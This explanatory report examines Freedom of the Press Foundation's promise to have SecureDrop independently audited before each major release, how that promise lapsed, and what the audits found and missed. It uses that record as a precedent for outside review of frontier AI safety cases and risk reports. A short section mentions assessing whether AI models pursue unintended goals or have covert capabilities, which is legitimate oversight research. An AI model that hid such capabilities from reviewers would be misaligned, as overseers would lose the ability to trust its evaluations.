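# Independent audits before each major release: SecureDrop's practice as a precedent for frontier AI safety cases

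## What did SecureDrop promise, and why compare it with AI safety cases?

SecureDrop is free, open-source software that news organizations run so that people can send them documents anonymously. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, has maintained it since October 2013. In January 2014 the foundation promised to have an outside team audit SecureDrop before every major version and to publish the results. Companies that build the most capable AI systems now write documents about the risks of their models, and outsiders have begun to check the arguments in them, but there is no settled practice for when to do these checks or how much of them to publish. The foundation's promise covers both questions for SecureDrop, and it is old enough to have a track record.

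### What SecureDrop does

A reporter can promise to protect a source and still fail, because phone and email companies keep records of who contacted whom. In many US leak prosecutions, the authorities could get these records from the companies in secret, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What Is SecureDrop?*. SecureDrop avoids relying on those companies by using two servers that each newsroom owns and keeps on its own premises. Anyone with a legal order has to bring it to the newsroom, which can contest it. The software also gives the newsroom as little information about sources as possible, because journalists cannot reveal a source whose identity they do not know. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk about the project, begins with the problem of journalists being able to reveal their sources.

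A source visits the newsroom's SecureDrop page through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by passing traffic through a series of relays. SecureDrop gives the source a unique codename for coming back to read replies and send more. The server encrypts documents as they arrive. Journalists used to carry the encrypted files by USB stick to a laptop that never went online. They now use a specially configured laptop called the SecureDrop Workstation, which opens files in isolation from the rest of the machine, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Welcome to SecureDrop’s documentation!* describes.

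The transparency advocate Aaron Swartz wrote the original program, DeadDrop, in partnership with the investigative reporter Kevin Poulsen. James Dolan, a security specialist, designed the protections around it. The New Yorker launched the first installation in May 2013. On October 15, Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) announced that it had taken over the project and renamed it SecureDrop. A small full-time team still maintains the software with help from volunteers, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *History and credits*.

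A flaw in SecureDrop can hurt someone. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Threat Model*, written for version 0.3, lists what different attackers could achieve. An attacker who took full control of the main server could see codenames as sources logged in and read their messages as they passed through. Files on the disk stay encrypted, but readable copies of submissions may remain in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. The attacker would still not learn the sources' internet addresses, because Tor hides them, as The Intercept noted in an article about one vulnerability. But what sources send can also identify them, since a document can carry its author's name in hidden data, and a message can mention something that only three people in an office knew. Sources who are identified risk harassment, imprisonment or violence, as the Tow Center points out. Few of them could check the code, even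 though it is public.

### The promise and its four parts

When the Freedom of the Press Foundation took over SecureDrop in October 2013, it said only that it planned to commission "regular security audits". It made a firmer promise three months later, when it published the second audit, by the German security firm Cure53. It said "a different team of experts" would audit each major version before newsrooms began to use it, and that it would publish the results every time. SecureDrop's developers had changed a lot of code since the first audit, and several more high-profile newsrooms were about to install the system.

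The promise has four parts, and the foundation could keep some of them while breaking others:

- An outside auditor. Someone other than the developers examines the software. The foundation went further in 2014 and promised a different team each time, presumably so that one team's blind spots would not carry over to the next audit.
- A trigger. A major version sets off an audit. In 2015, in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Announcing the latest security audit of SecureDrop*, the foundation explained that 0.2 and 0.3 counted as major, while releases such as 0.3.1 were only for fixing bugs and vulnerabilities. The foundation assigns those numbers itself, so it also decides when it owes an audit.
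- Timing. The audit comes before newsrooms get the new version, which gives the developers a chance to fix what the auditors find before any source depends on it.
- Publication. The results come out every time, including when they are embarrassing. For the Cure53 audit the foundation posted the full report.

The foundation did not promise to hold back a version that did badly in its audit, or to have the auditors return and check the repairs. It set no minimum for how much of the system each audit had to cover. Publication partly makes up for this, because readers of the full report can see what the auditors examined and how serious the problems were.

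### How a software audit runs

Here, "audit" means an examination by outsiders who have access to non-public material or a full test setup, and who then write a report. For example, in February 2026 the German firm X41 D-Sec audited SecureDrop Inbox, a newly rewritten application that journalists use to read submissions, before its first release (Femmer and Sesterhenn, 2026, *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*).

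The first step is to agree on what the auditors will examine and in which version. X41 examined a numbered prerelease of about 20,000 lines of code, along with the workstation it runs on. It did not look for new flaws in the workstation's operating system or examine the SecureDrop server. It also assumed that well-intentioned users would follow the installation guides.

Anyone can download SecureDrop's code, so the foundation mainly helped the auditors work faster. It gave them two laptops with the whole system already installed, a walkthrough of the code, and a chat channel to the developers.

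The auditors then work out how an attacker might approach the system, and they read the most exposed code by hand. They also run tools that scan the code for known kinds of mistakes, and others that feed a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Two people did all this in 16 person-days over three weeks.

Auditors record each weakness as a finding and rate its severity. X41 used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard that combines how easy a weakness is to exploit with how much damage it could do. Scores run from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and 9.0 or higher is critical. The worst finding in this audit was medium. An attacker who had already taken over the component that links the journalist's laptop to the server could read the journalist's replies to sources. X41 thought taking over that component would be very difficult.

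X41 finished its report on March 3. After the developers made fixes, the auditors retested each finding and marked it as fully, partly or not remediated. Of the four findings, one was fully fixed, one partly, and two not at all. The two open findings require changes to the server and to the linking component. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says in *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed* that it plans these changes for future versions.

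Some ratings also changed after discussion. X41 reclassified one finding as a note with no direct security impact after the foundation clarified how an attacker could reach it. X41 raised another from a note to low severity at the foundation's request. A client's influence on the ratings could be a problem, but in this case it worked in both directions, and the public report records the changes.

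The public version of the report came out in April. Femmer and Sesterhenn state that a test of this kind makes "no claim for full coverage". A good result means that two experienced people looked for three weeks and found nothing worse. This is useful to know, but it is far from proof that the software is secure.

### Frontier developers, safety cases and risk reports

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's transparency law for frontier AI, sets a more precise threshold based on computing power. According to National Law Review's summary, the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly usable "foundation model"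 with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Aviation and other industries use them too. A checklist can show that staff ran the standard tests, but in a safety case the developer also has to explain why the results mean that the risk is low enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

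Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a current AI system. The developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary abilities. The developer first asks experts which abilities would be dangerous, then presents test results showing that the model does not have them, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much more capable the model could become through improvements after release. Each piece of evidence could be wrong. For instance, the experts might overlook a dangerous ability, or the tests might fail to bring out one that the model has. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a safety case would be good enough, even for models of the near future.

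Risk reports are the nearest thing to a safety case that a frontier developer now publishes. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic committed to publishing these reports, and it released the first in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a risk report describes how the company's models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. It then assesses the overall risk.

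Parts of these reports read much like a safety case. The chapter on misalignment (roughly, models acting on goals their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But a risk report does not have to conclude that the models are safe. Anthropic says it will acknowledge significant risks where it sees them and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify them.

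The policy also differs from SecureDrop's on timing. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and says it will not publish one with each new model. Each report describes the company's models as of a particular day, called the coverage date. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer must read a less redacted version and publish an assessment. Anthropic calls this review an experiment because there are no well-established organizations or procedures for it.

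### Why the comparison is only an analogy

Freedom of the Press Foundation made its promise about one piece of newsroom software, SecureDrop, and never offered it as a model for AI. Whether the promise is a useful precedent for anything else is an open question.

With both SecureDrop and frontier AI, people who could be badly hurt have to rely on a system they cannot inspect, and the organization that knows the system best also benefits if it looks safe. SecureDrop's maintainers responded by committing in advance to an independent audit before each major release, so that they would not be deciding whether to call in an auditor when an audit was least convenient. A frontier developer about to release a model is under far more commercial pressure than a small nonprofit, which makes such a commitment more valuable and also harder to keep.

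The main difficulty is that an auditor can't work out what a model will do by reading its weights, the way they can with source code. A SecureDrop auditor can open a particular version of the code, find the line that handles a codename, work out what it does, and point to the mistake if there is one. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the example from Buhl and colleagues has a trillion of them. An auditor could look at every number and still not know how the model would respond to a request for help with a weapon. Research into the inner workings of models can recover some of this, but for now auditors have to rely heavily on tests, which only cover situations that somebody thought to try.

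The model also keeps changing. Developers save many checkpoints (copies of the weights from different points in training), and they can train a model further after testing it. They can also change the system without changing the weights, for example by giving the model new tools or adjusting the filters that block dangerous requests. Any of these changes could undermine a previously sound safety argument. SecureDrop changes too, but its developers number each version, and anyone can retrieve the exact code that the auditors read.

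A frontier developer can hire outside auditors and publish their report however often its models change. SecureDrop's promise of an audit "before each major version" is harder to carry over, because the version must stay the same while the auditors work and the developer needs some way to tell a major change from a minor one.

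## Did SecureDrop keep its promise?

The foundation kept its 2014 promise for one major version, 0.3, but then released at least six more versions that counted as major under its own definition without first publishing an audit of any of them. Outside teams have still audited some part of SecureDrop at least nine times since 2013, and the latest audit, in February 2026, finished before newsrooms got the software.

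### Nine audits in thirteen years

Six of the nine audits covered the main SecureDrop system, which receives documents from sources. Czeskis, Mah and colleagues (2013) did the first at the University of Washington, before the foundation took over, and reported it in *DeadDrop/StrongBox Security Assessment*. Cure53's *Pentest Report SecureDrop* describes the second. The security firm iSEC Partners did the next two, and Salas and Leon (2015) wrote up the later one in *SecureDrop Configuration Review & Application Penetration Test*. Leviathan Security did the fifth for the organization Sofwerx. The firm 7ASecurity did the sixth, and its team, Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues (2024), reported the results in *Pentest Report*.

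The other three audits covered the SecureDrop Workstation, the laptop on which journalists open what sources send. They are Include Security's *Security Assessment of SecureDrop's Virtual Machine Based Journalist Interface* (2018), Trail of Bits' *SecureDrop* (2020) and the X41 audit from 2026.

| Auditor | Dates | What they examined | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czeskis and colleagues, University of Washington | Code from June 4, 2013; report August 11, 2013 | DeadDrop, before it had version numbers | Eight researchers |
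| Cure53 | December 2–6, 2013 | Web application and server, shortly before 0.2.1 | Three testers, five days |
| iSEC Partners | June to mid-July 2014 | Prerelease of 0.3 | Several weeks |
| Salas and Leon, iSEC Partners | May 24 – June 5, 2015 | 0.3.3, mainly what had changed since the 2014 audit | Four person-weeks |
| Include Security | November 20–30, 2018 | Workstation | Eight days |
| Leviathan Security | Late 2018 | Main system | – |
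| Trail of Bits | December 2020 | Workstation | Eight weeks |
| Aranguren and colleagues, 7ASecurity | May and June 2024 | Server (2.9.0 release candidate) and the foundation's software repositories | 52 working days |
| Femmer and Sesterhenn, X41 D-Sec | February 9–27, 2026 | Workstation, with the rewritten application for journalists | 16 person-days |

The effort figures are only roughly comparable, because the auditors counted in different ways. Include Security gives two figures for its own effort, eight days in one passage and five in another. But 7ASecurity's audit was clearly large. If its 52 days are the combined time of its seven auditors, the audit took more than two and a half times as much work as iSEC's in 2015.

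### The one version that met the promise

DeadDrop had no version numbers, so Czeskis and colleagues identified the code they audited by its commit hash, a string of characters that picks out one exact state of the files. They cited the lack of versioning as one reason they thought the system wasn't ready for mass deployment. The New Yorker had already been using it for several weeks when they downloaded the code. As a result of the audit, the Freedom of the Press Foundation introduced version numbers, starting with 0.1, and displayed the current one on every page that sources and journalists see. The foundation later used these numbers to decide when to have an audit.

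Cure53's audit came a few weeks before the promise. By the time the Freedom of the Press Foundation published the results in *SecureDrop undergoes second security audit*, it had fixed the reported weaknesses in version 0.2.1. Version 0.3 was therefore the first major version the promise covered.

iSEC finished examining a prerelease of 0.3 by the middle of July 2014. The first two newsrooms, the Globe and Mail in Toronto and Gawker Media, installed 0.3 in February 2015, and the foundation announced it publicly in March. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Announcing the new version of SecureDrop* explains what happened in between. Some of the problems that iSEC had found took a long time to fix. For instance, the developers spent over a month looking for a way to clear readable copies of submissions from the server's memory, and in the end settled for rebooting the servers every 24 hours.

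Other repairs produced a lot of new code. iSEC had found weaknesses in how journalists logged in. The developers first wanted a minimal fix, to limit what they called "unaudited code (code written after the audit, because of the audit)". But that fix would have been awkward for journalists to use, so the developers wrote a new login system. They also decided that SecureDrop was too difficult to install and update, and rebuilt both processes. Every server now got a hardened version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which few newsrooms had set up on their own.

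The foundation formally kept all four parts of its promise for 0.3. The major version prompted an audit by a new outside team, iSEC, before release, and the foundation published the results. However, iSEC had never seen the login system or the installer that newsrooms received.

An outside team did check the new code a few months later, but only because someone posted a SecureDrop vulnerability to a public mailing list on April 1, 2015, without warning the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The foundation sent out a fix within 24 hours and found that the flaw hadn't affected any newsroom's installation. It then searched the code for similar mistakes and hired iSEC to review everything that had changed since the last audited version. The promise didn't require this audit, because the release it accompanied, 0.3.4, was a minor one. Newsrooms had been using the login system for about three months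 by the time Salas and Leon examined it and found some small flaws.

### What came out without an audit

The project lists no audits between July 2015 and late 2018. By the foundation's numbering, version 0.4 should have been audited next, but according to SecureDrop's *Releases*, the project had reached 0.9 by September 2018. After Leviathan's audit, the main system went about five and a half years without another. In that time the project released 1.0.0 and 2.0.0, which nearly anyone would take to be major releases from their numbers.

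| Release | Date | Main changes | Published audit of the changes first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | February 2015 | New login system, installer and automatic updates | Only of an earlier prerelease |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | By September 2018 | Various; 0.9 let other software connect to the journalists' side of the server | No |
| 1.0.0 | September 17, 2019 | Code moved to Python 3; support for a newer type of Tor address | No |
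| 2.0.0 | Mid-2021 | End of support for an old operating system and the old Tor addresses | No |
| 2.7.0 | November 7, 2023 | New encryption library | No, about six months later |
| Workstation 1.0.0 | 2024 | New versions of the underlying operating systems | No |
| 2.12.2 to 2.12.8 | April 22 – May 8, 2025 | New operating system on every server | No |
| Inbox 1.0.0 | 2026 | Rewritten application for journalists | Yes |

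The list of audits in the project's documentation is incomplete. It stops at five and omits all the workstation audits, so the foundation could have had other unlisted audits too.

Other records make a missing audit unlikely, though. The Freedom of the Press Foundation called 7ASecurity's audit the sixth, which matches the five on the list plus one. It called X41's audit the third to focus on the workstation, which leaves no room for another between 2020 and 2026. The developers' detailed plans for 2020 and 2021, preserved in SecureDrop's *Roadmap Archive*, include a finished item called "SecureDrop Workstation Audit 2" and a great deal of work on the server up to version 2.0.0, but no server audit. Someone may still have audited the server privately, but that wouldn't have kept the promise, which included publication.

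### From "every major release" to "major code changes"

In 2014 and 2015 the Freedom of the Press Foundation tied its audits to version numbers. On the documentation page that lists five audits, the foundation instead says its policy is to have an audit "before major code changes are shipped". Elsewhere on the page, it says that releases with "major architectural changes" go through an audit.

The switch must have happened after July 2015, but it is hard to date more precisely. The two new phrases also differ slightly in meaning. Rewriting the login system, for example, is a major change to the code but leaves the architecture (which machines there are, and what each is trusted to do) mostly as it was. In 2015 iSEC looked at all the new code in 0.3 and concluded that the architecture "remains the same". Under the narrower phrase, the foundation could have released that code without an audit.

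When the 2024 audit came out, the foundation described it as part of an "ongoing commitment to security testing" and didn't connect it to any particular change. In 2026 the foundation again cited its policy of having audits before it ships major code changes, and said X41's audit was in keeping with that policy.

### Why version numbers are a poor trigger

In spring 2025 the foundation replaced the operating system on every SecureDrop server. The upgrade went out in seven releases, numbered 2.12.2 to 2.12.8, that looked like routine bug fixes. According to *The point release that upgrades your entire OS*, by the SecureDrop maintainer legoktm, version 2.12.0 already contained the upgrade code in mid-March, and each server picked a random number from 1 to 5. Administrators then had slightly over a month to start the upgrade themselves. After that, each new release triggered the upgrade automatically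 on more servers, beginning with a fifth of the main servers on April 22. The developers staggered the upgrades so that a problem wouldn't take down many newsrooms' systems at once, and they caught a bug after the first round.

This was a careful way to do a risky upgrade, and the small version numbers were a side effect of doing it in stages. legoktm joked about "committing semver crimes", referring to semantic versioning, a convention under which the first number changes when an update could break other software that depends on the program. SecureDrop doesn't strictly follow this convention. Even if it did, the first number would indicate whether an update could break other software, not whether the update is secure.

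Version 2.0.0 shows the opposite problem. The developers' task list, SecureDrop's *2.0.0*, describes it as the first release without support for Ubuntu 16.04, an old operating system, or for an older type of Tor address. The replacements had arrived in earlier versions that sound less important. According to the SecureDrop release notes, 1.0.0 added the newer addresses, and 1.8.0 added support for the newer Ubuntu in March 2021. An auditor who waited for 2.0.0 would have started work after newsrooms had begun to rely on both.

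The 2015 definition also became impractical as the project sped up. Between March and December 2018, the project released six versions that were major under that definition, 0.6 to 0.11, about eight weeks apart. Version 0.8.0 mainly updated the kernel, removed a login step for people working directly at the server, and made small changes to the interface. X41's fairly short audit in 2026 took more than seven weeks from the first day of testing to the retest results. On the 2018 schedule, the foundation would have needed an auditor at work almost all the time, often on changes too minor to justify an audit.

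Requiring an audit before each major release also gives developers a reason to call a release minor, which avoids the expense and delay. Nothing suggests that SecureDrop's developers did this. They numbered their releases for convenience, and usually no audit depended on the number.

### Did the promise lapse, or did it improve?

A skeptic would say that the foundation made a clear promise, stopped keeping it, and later replaced it with one that is harder to break. Anyone can see that 1.0.0 is a new major version, but the foundation uses its own judgment to decide whether a change to the code is "major". It could also decide afterwards, calling whatever it had audited major and everything else routine.

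A more sympathetic reading is that the foundation moved its audits to where the new risks were. In a copy of the project's introduction on Ecosyste.ms, the developers say that most new features now go into the workstation and a future protocol, while the existing server continues to get security and bug fixes. SecureDrop had also said early on that a decision to adopt the workstation's design, which relies on the Qubes operating system to isolate the laptop's programs from one another, would "require a full audit". Include Security audited the workstation in November 2018, well before a trial with newsrooms began in April 2020. Trail of Bits audited it while it was still in what SecurityWeek called a limited pilot.

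Repeated audits of an old, stable server may also have less to find. In *Three years of SecureDrop*, legoktm (2025) wrote that the 2024 audit found nothing major "partly (largely?) because it's the sixth audit".

The sympathetic reading fits the workstation up to 2020, but it can't explain everything that happened to the server. In November 2023, version 2.7.0 replaced GnuPG, the program SecureDrop had used for encryption, with a newer one called Sequoia. It's hard to think of a more major server change, since a mistake here could expose what sources send. The audit by Aranguren and colleagues had the new encryption in scope, but it began in May 2024, about six months after the release. The workstation's 1.0.0 release is a less clear case. It moved to new versions of the underlying operating systems, which legoktm called a major upgrade. With that release, the Freedom of the Press Foundation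 opened the workstation to more newsrooms, more than three years after the Trail of Bits audit.

The original promise lapsed, and the foundation broke the later rule at least once. The later rule is still better, because it would have required an audit of the new encryption but not of 0.8.0. It would be stronger if the foundation listed in advance which kinds of changes require an audit, such as changes to code that handles encryption or logins.

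The 2026 audit shows the later rule working. Rewriting the journalists' application in a different programming language was a major code change. The new application had all its planned features by the end of 2025, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) said that its release would follow an audit in early 2026.

X41 examined a release candidate, a version that the developers expect to release unless someone finds a problem. The code was nearly finished and stayed the same during the audit, and there was still time to fix problems. X41 had checked the fixes by April 2, and the application came out later as SecureDrop Inbox 1.0.0. The developers mostly made small fixes after this audit, whereas in 2014 they had followed the audit with months of major new work. The version number would again have been little help, because X41's report lists the audited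 code as 1.6.0-rc1 for the workstation and 0.18.0-rc1 for the client.

The audit left out the server and the website for sources, according to X41 D-Sec's *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026). But the Inbox needs a new method of exchanging data with the server. The foundation enabled that method for newsrooms in server version 2.15.0 on April 16, according to the SecureDrop release notes. The last known audit of the server was in 2024. Femmer and Sesterhenn recommended auditing the server's code as well, because a break-in there would do the most damage.

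## What did the audits find, and what did they miss?

Seven of SecureDrop's nine audits have published severity ratings. In those seven, the auditors rated three flaws high-severity and none critical. But two other serious flaws got into released versions. An anonymous group publicized one in 2015, and SecureDrop's developers found the other in 2017. The first probably entered the code shortly after an audit. The second was probably already there during a later audit, and the auditors missed it.

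### Findings by severity

Two of the three high-severity findings came from iSEC's 2014 audit of the 0.3 prerelease. One of those two was in third-party software that SecureDrop relied on, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Trail of Bits reported the third in its 2020 audit of the workstation. SecurityWeek's *SecureDrop Workstation Gets Post-Audit Security Refresh* explained that an attacker who had taken over a newsroom's server could have used this flaw to plant files on the journalist's laptop and possibly run code there.

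The two later server audits with published counts found no flaws rated above medium severity. The worst flaw reported in 7ASecurity's 2024 *SecureDrop Security Audit* could have let an attacker tamper with administrators' login settings.

| Audit | Findings | Repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Washington, 2013 | No ratings or total | Some under way when the report came out |
| Cure53, 2013 | 11, all low or medium | Some during the test, the rest by 0.2.1 |
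| iSEC, 2014 | 10, including 2 high | All addressed in 0.3, one only by a workaround |
| iSEC, 2015 | 10: 1 medium, 2 low, 7 informational | Short-term advice followed in 0.3.4; for the medium and low findings, this was to accept the risk |
| Include Security, 2018 | 7: 5 low, 2 informational | – |
| Trail of Bits, 2020 | 26: 1 high, 6 medium, 7 low, 12 informational | High and medium findings fixed and retested |
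| 7ASecurity, 2024 | 3: 1 medium, 2 low; also 15 recommendations | All 3 fixed in 2.10.0 and retested |
| X41, 2026 | 4: 1 medium, 3 low; also 26 informational notes | 2 fixed at least partly before release, 2 left for later |

An informational finding poses no immediate risk but is worth fixing as good practice. The table omits Leviathan's 2018 audit, which has no published counts.

The totals in the table can't be read as a trend, because some auditors looked at the server and others at the workstation, and they counted in different ways. *Pentest-Report SecureDrop 12.2013* (Heiderich, K. and Fäßler, 2013) gives Cure53's total as eleven, but its index lists twelve weaknesses and its text describes thirteen. It also leaves out everything that the University of Washington team had already reported, whether or not the developers had fixed it.

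iSEC and X41 also used different severity scales, so the same flaw could easily get a different rating from each firm. In 2015 iSEC rated severity by the harm to users and to the client, and rated the difficulty of an attack separately. Its "low" category included risks that the client hadn't said were important. X41's scores combine harm and difficulty and leave out business considerations.

What an audit finds also depends on where the auditors look. Leon (2015) wrote in *iSEC reviews SecureDrop* that the first two audits had caught most of the easy flaws. But those audits had concentrated on the web application, so in 2014 the foundation asked iSEC to examine both the application and everything it ran on. Many of the findings were outside the application, for example in the firewall rules and security update settings.

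### What the flaws could have done

The University of Washington team worried as much about how people would use the system as about its code. Czeskis and colleagues found errors in the installation instructions, and noted that journalists needed to be comfortable with encryption software and that sources had to remove identifying data from their own documents. They concluded that the system was not ready for use by non-experts against "nation-state capable adversaries". They also found a problem that reading the code could not have revealed. They sent The New Yorker test documents that asked the staff to reply, but more than nine weeks later they had heard nothing and couldn't tell whether the magazine had received the documents.

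Some of the flaws Cure53 found could have affected sources directly. Links on SecureDrop's pages could reveal to an outside website that a visitor had just come from SecureDrop. A journalist's message containing certain characters could lock a source out of their account.

Most of the weaknesses auditors have reported since then would help only an attacker who had already broken through another defense. iSEC thought this was true of most of its 2014 findings. An attacker would need control of the server to exploit the high-severity flaw in the workstation, and control of the component that links the laptop to the server to exploit X41's worst finding. This is a good sign for SecureDrop's design, which puts several barriers between an attacker and a source. It also means many of the severity ratings depend on the other barriers working as the auditors assume.

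The audits found some kinds of mistakes more than once. In 2013 Cure53 found that the server checked file locations too loosely and accepted file names chosen by the sender without sanitizing them. Seven years later Trail of Bits found similar problems in the workstation, including the high-severity one, where the journalist's application let the server choose where a downloaded file went. The developers had been told about this type of mistake, but the workstation was new code. Salas and Leon had recommended automated tests before each release to stop old mistakes from returning, but such tests help most with code that already exists.

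The two workstation audits before 2026 had very different results. Include Security found nothing above low severity in 2018, while Trail of Bits found one high-severity and six medium-severity problems in 2020. Trail of Bits spent eight weeks on its audit, compared with Include Security's eight days, and the developers had worked on the software for another two years. It's hard to know how much of the difference comes from the longer audit and how much from new flaws without comparing the two versions of the code.

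### What the developers fixed and what they left

The foundation generally fixed the most serious findings. During Cure53's five-day test, the developers fixed several weaknesses and the auditors checked the fixes. By the time SecurityWeek reported on the Trail of Bits audit, the developers had released fixes for the high- and medium-severity findings, and the auditors had checked them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop completes sixth security audit* lists all three of 7ASecurity's findings as fixed in 2.10.0, although 7ASecurity had examined a release candidate for 2.9.0.

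When the Freedom of the Press Foundation published the 2015 audit, it announced that it had implemented all of iSEC's short-term solutions, but some of these left the weakness in place. For the one medium and two low findings, iSEC's short-term solution was "Accept this risk." The medium finding was that SecureDrop servers fetched operating system updates over unencrypted connections, which could help an attacker identify the servers or block their updates. Accepting this risk was reasonable because Ubuntu's encrypted alternatives were "limited, if any", but someone who read only the announcement might have assumed that the weakness was gone.

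The hardest problem in the 2014 audit was that parts of a source's message could stay readable in the server's memory for hours. iSEC initially blamed Python, which the SecureDrop application is written in, because Python programs have little control over when they erase data. The developers built a test system to search a copy of the server's entire memory after a submission. They found that Apache, the separate program that handles web requests, also kept copies, so iSEC's proposed fixes would not have been enough.

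Restarting Apache cleared the copies, but it could interrupt a source's long upload. The developers decided that a complete fix would require rewriting the application in a language such as C, so they settled for the daily reboot. The Freedom of the Press Foundation counted the finding as resolved, though it called its own fix a "kludge".

The underlying problem is that the server receives sources' messages in readable form and then encrypts them. Femmer and Sesterhenn noted this again in 2026, as one of X41's informational findings. In its response, the Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed this and three other notes to SecureDrop's basic architecture, which it hopes to replace with a new protocol. The design is still in use almost twelve years after a 2014 audit identified one of its consequences.

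Another of X41's findings led to a quicker repair. The workstation prepares documents for printing in an isolated environment, but documents from several sources could pass through the same one, so a malicious document might have altered one from another source. The developers gave printing its own temporary environment and made the same change in the older application that newsrooms were already using. X41 describes the problem as fully mitigated in its summary but only "partly" in its table of findings. The foundation also calls the repair partial and plans to sanitize documents before printing them.

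### How version 0.3 gained a flaw after its audit

SecureDrop 0.3 introduced a new login system in response to two findings from iSEC's audit, which ended by mid-July 2014. One was a way to bypass the second login step, which asks for a one-time code in addition to the usual credentials.

On April 1, 2015, an anonymous group publicly disclosed a flaw in version 0.3. *SECUREDROP >= 0.3* (Elliptic TAO Team, 2015) reports that the page for adding users did not check whether the visitor was an administrator. Anyone who could reach the page could create an administrator account, then impersonate journalists to their sources or delete material.

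The group dated the flaw to a change the developers made on July 29, 2014, about two weeks after iSEC finished. If this is right, the flaw entered with code that the developers wrote because of iSEC's findings, and was not in the code that iSEC examined.

This is an inference, and Elliptic TAO Team is not a very reliable source. The group claimed to be a government intelligence unit and accused the foundation of planting a backdoor, with no evidence of intent. It also said the change came just after the University of Washington's review, but that review had ended almost a year earlier. Other evidence does support the date. Salas and Leon list the rewritten journalist interface among the changes made after the version that iSEC audited in 2014, and mention that the new interface had a section for administrators, where a page for adding users would naturally belong.

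The foundation sent out a fix within 24 hours. The flaw hadn't affected any newsroom, which the foundation credited to SecureDrop's other layers of defense. For example, outsiders can't normally connect to the journalists' side of the server, because Tor first requires a credential from the newsroom.

Several of the ten findings in iSEC's follow-up audit were in the new login code. An attacker might have been able to work out which usernames were real, or tie up the server by submitting an enormous password. The developers had also left in a debugging line that printed passwords in readable form. Salas and Leon rated this informational because the server didn't seem to save the output anywhere. None of these problems was disastrous, but an outside reader can find mistakes like these in new code.

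A retest can catch some of these problems. Under Femmer and Sesterhenn's scale, a finding counts as "not" remediated if the repair "introduces a new issue", so the auditors have to examine the repair as well as check that the old weakness is gone. That works well when the repair is a few lines long, but a new login system is large enough to need its own audit.

The developers had a good reason to choose the larger repair in 2014, since a confusing login page also weakens security. But they could have asked iSEC to return before the release. A frontier developer would face a similar decision if it retrained a model to fix a problem an auditor had found, because the extra training could also change other behavior.

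### The installer flaw that an audit probably missed

When a newsroom first sets up SecureDrop, the installer downloads supporting software from volunteer-run servers. It is supposed to check a digital signature on each package to make sure nobody has replaced it with something malicious. In October 2017, the foundation's engineers found that the installer skipped this check for three packages. Cybersecurity Help's *Man-in-the-middle attack in SecureDrop* (2017) identifies them as Tor, the keys used to verify Tor's software, and a program that keeps the server's clock accurate.

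An attacker who exploited the flaw could have taken control of the server and read what sources sent. This would have been very difficult, because the attacker had to know when a newsroom was installing SecureDrop and interfere with its network traffic during a window that The Intercept said lasted seconds. The lead developer told NPR (2017) that installation logs from several organizations showed no sign of an attack.

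CyberScoop's *High-severity vulnerability found in SecureDrop system* reported that The New York Times was reinstalling the software, while other organizations thought an attack was too unlikely to justify reinstalling it. The Intercept bought new hardware and generated new encryption keys. The developers fixed the vulnerability in version 0.4.4.

The flaw was probably already there when iSEC audited version 0.3.3 in May and June 2015. The Intercept described it as three years old, which would mean roughly October 2014, while NPR dated it to 2015. Both could be right, because the developers rebuilt the installer after the 2014 audit and newsrooms first received the rebuilt version in February 2015. iSEC would have had no chance of finding the flaw only if the developers introduced it in the second half of 2015, which is hard to reconcile with The Intercept's account. This conclusion is based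 on the reported dates, though, and the code's history would be better evidence.

Salas and Leon write that iSEC's audit was also meant to cover the new installation scripts. In SecureDrop's environment, however, they say they concentrated on the firewall, the operating system's protections and the settings of several programs. Their list does not include how the installer obtained its software.

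Salas and Leon still came close to finding the flaw. Their medium-severity finding was that servers downloaded packages over unencrypted connections, and in explaining it they wrote that Ubuntu's package manager "verifies the signatures of packages". It normally does, which is one reason unencrypted downloads are not a bigger problem, but the installer had made an exception for three packages. If they had tested their assumption, they would probably have found a more serious flaw than any in their report.

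Two consultants had two weeks for this audit, with help from a third in the second week. They had to cover the login system, the new kernel and the installer, so it isn't surprising that they missed something. The foundation's own engineers had found the flaw by the next known server audit, in late 2018.

### What auditors say about their own limits

The auditors didn't claim to have found everything. The opening pages of the 2015 report warn that using iSEC's services "does not guarantee the security of a system", and Salas and Leon describe their work as "best effort" within the time available. In 2026, Femmer and Sesterhenn thought they had enough time for good coverage but still wrote that it is "practically never possible to rule out" further weaknesses. According to SecurityWeek, Trail of Bits could not break into the workstation from the internet but cautioned that this didn't mean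 the software was free of bugs.

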